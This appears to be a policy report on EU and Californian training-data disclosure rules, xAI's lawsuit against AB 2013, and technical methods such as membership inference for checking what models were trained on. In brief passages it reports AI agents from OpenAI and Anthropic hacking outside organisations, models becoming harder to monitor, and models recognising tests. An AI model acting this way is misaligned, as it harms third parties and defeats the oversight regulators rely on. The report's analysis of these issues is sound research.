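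A copyright holder who reads the summary must still prove in court that the developer used their work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out. Demanding more disclosure calls for caution because, according to the same article, public disclosures in Europe could expose developers to lawsuits in the United States, and some might decide not to launch their models in the EU.

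Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that finer detail of the same kind would help much. A list of contents does not show why the developer chose them. For example, large developers run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how those crawlers select pages, and research on other crawlers suggests that such selection can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Someone who wanted a developer to correct that bias would need to know the selection rule as well as the sites collected.

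The Commission has a reasonable argument for withholding some of this information from the public, since competitors would also read the summaries. This argument does not apply to regulators, and the Act gives the AI Office access to more than the public receives.

### Who has published, and how well

The first systematic study of the summaries found only four. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched the web, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) They began with six prominent developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. Elsewhere they found the four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the Act.

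They scored each document on up to 242 measures, each a single check such as whether the developer had given its name. Each answer earned full, half or no marks, and more important answers carried more weight. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score reflects how easily readers can obtain and understand the information.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
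|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it followed all relevant laws on personal information. Its document also left out the section on user data.

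The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, which is easier for a developer with little to declare. Bria trained its model only on licensed images, for which the form requires little more than ticking two boxes. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the documents but did not audit the data behind them, so a false answer that was clear and plausible might have scored as well as a true one. Still, the study shows that small organisations could complete the form, which makes it hard to argue that the largest companies lacked the means.

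All six large developers have published summaries since then. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the Dublin research group behind the study, now covers 80 summaries. Most of the six companies' summaries have a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The group also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. This list is preliminary, and one summary may cover several models.

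IBM and Writer, two of the three highest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, are on the list of missing summaries, IBM for four models and Writer for two. A company can evidently score well on one measure of openness without publishing its EU summary where a thorough search would find it. There is no official register of summaries, and in August the group found OpenAI's on a general help page about the Act, separate from its model documentation.

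Large developers have mostly failed to provide the most specific information the form requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but a reader of Anthropic's summary could not tell whether the company had scraped Reddit. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the version they used, although the archive changes over time. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners would not know what to block.

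OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a month after enforcement began, has the same gaps. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", where it should list domains. When asked whether it has licences from rightsholders, OpenAI adds a third box, "Other", instead of ticking yes or no, and explains that it enters into broad partnerships. It says it collected crawled data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but doesn't explain how collection could have begun before the company was founded in 2015.

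Some of the answers are informative. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra on data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It says it also used specialised models, some its own and some from other companies, but it does not name them. An investigator who suspected that a teacher model had passed on a trait through unrelated text would know to examine the three named models, but would not know which others to examine or how many there were.

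### What only the regulator can see

The public form does not cover testing. A separate part of Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and the results of its evaluations. The documentation must also describe where the data came from, how developers selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and bias. The AI Office can obtain this documentation on request, but the public cannot. Developers of free, open models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk.

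"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with serious cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission accepts for this purpose. Developers who sign its safety chapter report each model's risks and test results to the AI Office around the time of release. They must publish a summary of this report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

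The Act requires every developer to publish some information about its training data, but it requires detailed test reports only for the most capable models, and those reports go mainly to the regulator. A customer could not learn from the public summary which version of a model earned an advertised score.

The Commission can demand documents and other information under Article 91, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

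### Which steps of correction the Act serves

The public summary does little to help people notice faults in a model. A Maltese speaker could not tell from a description such as OpenAI's "substantial representation across EU official languages" whether to expect mistakes in Maltese. The date when the developer last collected data is more useful. If the developer has not trained the model further, a tester can be fairly sure that questions written after that date were not in the training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a date of 6 August 2026 but also covers the types and quantities of data for later releases of the model, so the date may not apply to those releases.

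Once someone has found a fault in a public dataset, the summaries could show which models may have inherited it. If the form had existed when Thiel found illegal images in LAION-5B, developers that had used the dataset as a large source would have had to name it. Outsiders could then have listed the affected image generators instead of depending on what companies told reporters. This works only for public datasets above the threshold. The summary would probably not reveal a fault in private data or in the instructions to human raters, which is where the medical chatbot's fault might lie.

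The AI Office is in a much better position to trace a cause because it can demand the developer's records. However, the European Commission says that, in line with another of the Act's recitals, the Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used a particular work. Maynard observes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the answers are self-reported and that nobody outside the company confirms a "no" on user data or scraping. The AI Office could probably ask for evidence if it had reason to doubt an answer, but a reader of the summary has little chance of finding such a reason.

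The Commission has a strong but narrow power to order remedies. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to meet its duties under Article 53, or to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses for children would not obviously qualify, and the person harmed might have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices. If a fault does qualify, the Commission could evaluate the model again after the repair. The Act is therefore better suited to checking remedies than to finding everyday faults.

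So far the Act has been most effective at getting missing summaries published. Anyone can notice that a summary is missing, the remedy is obvious, and readers can check that it has been published. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began, although the company had been publishing test results for the model since at least February. In early August the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of fines helped.

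The summaries have improved less in quality than in quantity. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assessed OpenAI's June summary for that model and gave it a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary scored 93% for transparency on synthetic data but only 35% on its description of private datasets. Its section on scraped data scored 24% for usefulness. OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra received the same two overall grades.

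### The first requests and a disputed inquiry

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. These companies included developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, how they took outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitored models after release.

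Companies must answer these requests. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes a change from the cooperative approach of the first year. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could be important for noticing faults, since an employee or a business customer may know things that are not in the summary or the model's answers.

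In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

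It is unclear whether the Act applies. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' testing. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, although the developer never meant to test it there. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could order changes to a released model but might be unable to make a developer change how it tests unreleased ones, even if the tests harm other people.

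The Commission has continued to ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office can rely on answers to such questions only as far as it can check them. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, warns that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it also seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations, in which assessors work inside a company.

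Even a well-staffed regulator might ask for the wrong records. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that a developer's safety claims depend on decisions that the Act does not require it to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public list of these decisions, which developers would have to explain but could still make as they wished. Without such an explanation, the AI Office could receive all the test results and still not know why the developer considered them good enough to release the model.

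## California's disclosure laws and the xAI lawsuit

California, like the European Union, has rules on both training data and testing. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report on how they assess catastrophic risks. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models and now calls itself SpaceXAI, has sued to block AB 2013. Some of its arguments would threaten many other disclosure laws if judges accepted them.

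### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and makes it publicly available to Californians. It covers both free and paid systems, including those released as far back as January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with public weights, so a hobbyist who releases a fine-tuned version of an open model might have to publish a summary of the training data. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, as well as defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

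Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website, covering at least twelve topics.

| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether it bought or licensed them; when it collected the data and whether it is still collecting |
| Contents | The number of data points, which may be a range; the types of data points |
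| Legal status | Whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent; whether it includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information |
| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; any cleaning or processing; when the developer first used the data; whether it used synthetic data |

The law's definition of training includes testing and validation, so a summary should also describe the data used for those purposes. If developers named their test sets, outsiders would know which benchmarks to examine for contamination. But the law does not require them to publish test results.

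The law also does not provide a form to fill in or define "high-level". An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. According to Shen and colleagues, a committee changed this to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility. Later amendments let developers give general ranges for the amount of data.

### What the companies have published

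OpenAI says in its statement that it uses "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data", and mentions synthetic data and data from partners, users and human trainers. Google published one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, saying that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail, including some information about how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues judge that none of these statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to change how developers use data.

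Google's wording is hard to prove wrong because it would be true of almost any large dataset. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with food labels. When US law began to require labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be punished for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. The unnecessary listings at least protect people with allergies, but a statement that the data "may include" copyrighted works doesn't let an author find out whether a particular book was used or whether a particular Google product was trained on such works.

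Popular AI reports that OpenAI's California statement dates the start of the company's data collection to around 2018, while its European summary for GPT-6 Astra lists crawled data going back to roughly March 2013. Both dates could be right, for example if someone else collected the older pages, but AB 2013 does not give any agency the job of asking about the difference.

### Who would enforce the law

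AB 2013 contains no penalties and no procedure for checking a summary. To enforce the law, the state's Attorney General would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated a missing summary as twelve violations, one for each required topic, the maximum would be $30,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every affected user, but a developer cannot know which method a court would choose. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

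Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. Shen and colleagues explain that a person suing under the Unfair Competition Law would have to show that the failure to disclose caused them a financial loss. An author could not rely on harm from the training itself or collect the civil penalties, so a copyright lawsuit would usually be more attractive.

This gives developers a reason to disclose little. An honest, detailed summary could provide evidence for a copyright or privacy lawsuit, while an inadequate one risks a comparatively small penalty. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

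They call the difference between the duty to disclose and the means of enforcing it the "enforcement gap", and use food labels to show how large it can become. Between 1998 and 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. The agency also stopped its random checks of vitamin labels. Competitors sometimes tried to enforce the rules themselves. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims while a federal agency was investigating POM's own health claims.

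Claims about food should be easier to check than claims about training data. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's answers whether its developer bought a dataset, obtained consent, or left something out of the summary. An agency checking those statements would need the developer's records and staff who could understand them.

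### The trade-secret objection

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and published a short summary of its own training data the next day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal court to suspend enforcement of AB 2013 while the case continued.

xAI first argues that the law takes its property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this protection can extend to trade secrets. AB 2013 provides no compensation.

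xAI says that its secrets include the sources of its datasets, their size and its methods of cleaning them. Many developers might train a legal model on text from court websites, for example, but one that also used a less obvious source might gain an advantage. If it had to name the source, rivals could go and get the same data. xAI argues that customers would gain little in return, because they care about how well a model works and lack the expertise to judge it by its data.

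xAI calls the law an outright seizure because a trade secret is destroyed once it is made public. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal such valuable information. For example, if xAI had invented a better rule for filtering data, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. The law also does not require developers to disclose how they divide their data between pre-training and later stages.

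Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without apparent difficulty, which strengthens this reply. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would probably have to explain why an equally general statement would harm it more than them. xAI says that the summary it published in December reveals no trade secrets, but its real concern is that the state might demand more.

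xAI also makes a more conventional argument, that even if the law is not a seizure, it damages the company's property enough to require compensation. Courts deciding such claims weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the rule, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. On the last point, xAI says it began building its datasets in early 2023, and legislators did not introduce AB 2013 until January 2024.

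Hattingh answers that California already requires disclosures about products such as cookware and pesticides, and that no established rule protected summaries of AI training data, so a company entering such a new industry should have expected regulation. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, which companies are free to refuse by not selling there. But Hattingh accepts that this argument is much weaker for older models, because a company cannot undo having offered them.

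On the law's purpose, Hattingh thinks xAI underestimates the range of people who could use the information. Researchers and journalists could interpret it for the public. Collection dates could show where a model's knowledge is out of date, and the data's sources could help researchers assess the risk of poisoned data or contaminated tests. Hattingh concedes that a developer could meet some of these needs by disclosing the information to a regulator instead of the public.

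This concession may be the part of the argument that matters most for correcting faults. Someone tracing a fault often needs the name of a dataset or the exact filtering rule, which are the details a company has the best case for keeping from competitors. xAI's objection to publishing AB 2013's summaries would therefore grow stronger as the summaries became more useful for tracing faults. But a developer could disclose some useful facts, such as when it stopped collecting data or whether it trained on users' conversations, without helping a rival build a better model.

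### The first ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI had to show that it was likely to win the case, and he found that it had not done so on any of its claims.

The judge accepted that datasets and details about them could qualify as trade secrets. But xAI had relied on what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It can still try to prove this later. Describing the secrets to a court need not make them public, since judges in other AI cases have issued orders protecting training data.

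xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. How hard the law is to defend depends on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
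| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early evidence |
| The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case | The disclosures are factual and uncontroversial, and are neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

xAI argued for the strictest test partly because the law exempts security, aviation and defence systems, which it says amounts to favouring some speakers' purposes over others. It also said that the state wanted to influence what models say by exposing data it considered biased. The judge found no such intention in the law. The passage about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

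He instead treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they give people information about a product they might use. He found the argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them hard to believe. But he did not have enough evidence to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

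Third, xAI claims that the law is too vague to obey. It says it cannot tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The judge was not persuaded that "dataset" was unclear, because xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint. He wanted more evidence before deciding the rest of the claim.

Shen and colleagues want more transparency, but like xAI they criticise the lack of a standard format. They say it makes summaries hard to compare and compliance hard to monitor. California could solve both problems with a form like the European one. But a form that required specific answers would make it easier for xAI to identify a secret it had to reveal.

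### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it said that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which could not justify forcing a company to speak. California replied that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

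Several organisations that are not parties to the case filed amicus briefs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), supported by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels. It gave the example of a parent who wants to know whether a child's chatbot was trained on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse images. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported California. The Institute argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

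The ingredient-label comparison is a good argument that the law is constitutional, since courts have long allowed such labels, but a weaker argument that it will work. A parent could act on a dataset's name, but a phrase such as "publicly available data" would not reveal whether a developer had used LAION-5B.

Another argument for the law has the same problem. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), says that removing certain data is probably the best protection against people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned their data, but a general statement that they removed harmful material would not show what they removed or how much they missed.

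The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is difficult for California because the law describes its twelve topics as a minimum. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement for now, and the district court has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules. Developers must publish their summaries in the meantime.

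### Would longer lists lead to corrections?

Even if California wins and developers publish detailed summaries, they may not change their behaviour, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Few people will read long technical disclosures, just as few home buyers can absorb the 50 or so forms that come with a US federal home loan. The researchers therefore recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can explain them to others. The AI Accountability Lab does this in Europe by grading summaries against the official form. California has no such form, so anyone comparing its summaries would first have to decide what a complete one should contain.

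Longer lists would still leave out the developer's reasons, and Orr objects to the European summaries for the same omission. Orr adds that developers build datasets through trial and error, improvising many decisions. Documentation written afterwards tends to make this process look orderly, so readers cannot see where the developer could have chosen differently. Orr's examples of such choices include how companies acquire and label data and how they decide whether it is suitable.

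In the case of the medical chatbot, a list that included the outdated reference book would be enough for a regulator to order the book's removal. But if the developer had chosen the book because its filter favoured long, well-edited texts regardless of age, the next model might learn from another outdated book, and the regulator would need to know about the filter to prevent that. Orr is right that lists are insufficient for this kind of correction, but they can be enough when the fault lies in identifiable items, such as the illegal links in LAION-5B.

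AB 412, a stricter Californian bill, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that compliance would be impossible. The practical difficulties are serious. In the United States, a work has copyright as soon as its author creates it, and registration is a separate step that many authors never take. Web pages usually do not show whether the stories or photographs on them are registered. A developer would have to compare billions of pages with the registration records and decide how to treat excerpts, altered copies and works that share a title.

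This objection is much weaker against a rule that lets authors ask about their own works. If an author supplied the text of a novel, the developer could search for it without first identifying every other registered work. Such a rule would provide a form of membership access.

For faults other than copyright infringement, a list of registered works would help only by chance. It might include the chatbot's outdated reference book, but it would not include an unregistered web page with the same wrong dose or the ratings used to train the chatbot to sound confident.

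### SB 53 and catastrophic risks

SB 53 deals with testing, but only for the most capable models and the most serious risks. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

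| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow what they publish |
| Report at release | Developers describe a new model's intended uses and restrictions; large developers also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
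| Internal use | Large developers regularly send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company |

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can act against a dishonest report as well as a missing one. The state would need evidence from inside the company to prove dishonesty, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

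Developers can put the information required at release in a system card, as many already did with similar information. SB 53 does not require particular tests or set pass marks. It also does not specifically require developers to say how many versions they tried or how often a model recognised that it was being tested, so a report could comply and still be hard to interpret. The medical chatbot's wrong doses would probably fall outside the law unless they harmed more than 50 people in what counted as a single incident.

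Companies may leave trade secrets out of the documents they publish under SB 53. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Hattingh expects this exception, together with the strong public interest in preventing mass deaths, to make SB 53 harder to challenge than AB 2013. However, outsiders cannot check whether a removed passage was a trade secret.

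It also doesn't answer xAI's free-speech claim, which would apply to a compulsory safety report even if the report contained no secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but that a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, expects California to win. But he warns that even unsuccessful lawsuits do harm, because repeated requests for injunctions could lead to these laws being suspended unpredictably while AI companies release more capable models.

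## How an outsider could check what a model was trained on

The European and Californian laws both rely on developers to describe their own training data. Checking a description means finding out whether the developer used the data it declared and whether it left anything out. Suppose a developer says it trained a medical model on a licensed archive of journals. It may have used only a fraction of the archive, or it may have used all of it and a pirate library as well. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes how a developer could train first on text it had scraped privately and then on the trust's data. The developer could then describe its use of the trust's data truthfully without disclosing the scraped text.

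Omissions from a list of training texts are harder to find because, as Shen and colleagues point out, an outsider doesn't know which texts to test for. Although a novelist can test for one novel, nobody can test for every text that might be missing.

### Guessing from a model's behaviour

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. For language models, most tests use the probability the model gives to each token of the document. Training on a document tends to raise these probabilities, so a high average suggests that the model was trained on it. Anyone can calculate the probabilities if the developer has published the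 weights, but a chatbot that returns only text does not reveal them.

Because a model also gives high probabilities to simple or familiar text that was not in its training data, some tests compare its probabilities with those of a reference model, ideally a similar one that was not trained on the document.

Researchers usually report the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than a random document from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. None got above 0.6, except on computer code.

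"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular document. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text, often passing over it only about once, so each document leaves little trace. Text the model hasn't seen also overlaps with text it has. In Wikipedia articles outside the training data, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

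Some tests had seemed much better because researchers compared old documents with ones written after the model's training, so the tests may only have been detecting the documents' age. The problem persists. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports scores of up to 0.958 on Wikipedia articles divided by date. On several such datasets, simple classifiers that never used the model have beaten the published tests.

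### Stronger tests

The early tests might have failed because they used too little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training more than 4,000 reference models, so that they could compare models trained on a given document with models that weren't. The test's scores were better than guessing but stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Of the 1,000 documents the test most strongly identified as training data for one model, 287 had not been used to train it.

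More recent studies have used OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit that publishes its models' training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared documents from that data with documents outside it that had similar wording and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best of 18 tests for telling the two groups apart had an average score of 0.68. When the researchers made the groups less alike, some scores changed by as much as 0.42.

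Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, using 50 billion tokens. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the data. As a reference, they used Ai2's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. No outsider investigating a commercial model would have such a good reference.

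Even with this advantage, the test scored only 0.767 on documents the model had seen once. When the researchers set it to flag at most 1% of unseen documents, it caught 3.8% of the seen ones. If only 0.2% of the tested documents had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 it flagged would be false alarms. A refined version caught 8.8% of the seen documents. Repetition made a much larger difference. The original test caught 79% of scientific papers the model had seen eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

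Collections of documents are much easier to detect than single documents, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. With 13 pairs of seen and unseen documents, Banaei and colleagues had about an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the seen documents. They needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) as the reference. After later fine-tuning, 89% of the average effect remained.

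A publisher with thousands of articles is therefore in a better position than the author of one, but only if it can find comparable articles that the developer did not use. When Banaei and colleagues instead compared 13 scientific papers with posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. It had trained on neither the papers nor the posts.

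### Why some researchers reject these tests as proof

A judge would want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can calculate this for a commercial model. An outsider would have to train versions of the model without the disputed document and see how often the test gave an equally suspicious result. But outsiders do not have the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and training even one large model is extremely expensive.

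Substitutes for that experiment have their own flaws. Documents written after the model's training differ from earlier ones in date and subject. A newspaper could compare its published article with an unpublished draft, but other websites may have quoted or discussed the published version. If the model trained on those websites, it could predict the published text better than the draft without having trained on the article itself.

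Banaei and colleagues could measure false alarms because they controlled the data and assigned the documents by coin toss. Their results show that training leaves usable evidence but do not resolve the objection for a secret dataset.

False alarms also add up when many people run a test. If 10,000 authors whose books a developer had never used each ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 100 of them would wrongly conclude that it had used them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about AI-generated images and video, warns of this problem and notes that even a correct finding that a work was used does not show whether the developer had permission.

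Zhang and colleagues propose methods that avoid the problem, including planted markers. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, it would rank all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the article, the true number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the first *k* of *N* possibilities is at most *k*/*N*. For example, it would land in the top 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. The site can calculate this without knowing what is in the developer's data, provided that it chose the number at random and the model did not learn it from another page.

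However, the site must plant the number before the developer collects the page, and the developer might filter it out. The model may also fail to memorize it, so an ordinary ranking doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on the page.

A model's ability to recite a long, distinctive passage is also strong evidence that it was trained on that passage, because it would be very unlikely to do so by chance. But most training text can't be extracted this way. In a realistic number of attempts, Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the documents that their test had correctly identified as training data.

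### Replaying parts of the training

All these methods start with a document that somebody already suspects was in the training data. Checking for undeclared data requires evidence about the training process. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose proof-of-training-data, in which the developer records the training process and a trusted verifier repeats parts of it.

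1. The developer computes a hash of each piece of data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. It combines these hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed, then confirms that the starting weights and data order match it and that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
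4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment. A model does especially well on data it has just seen, so the verifier samples about 1% of the segment's data and checks that the model improved on it more than on data held back from training. The verifier also looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
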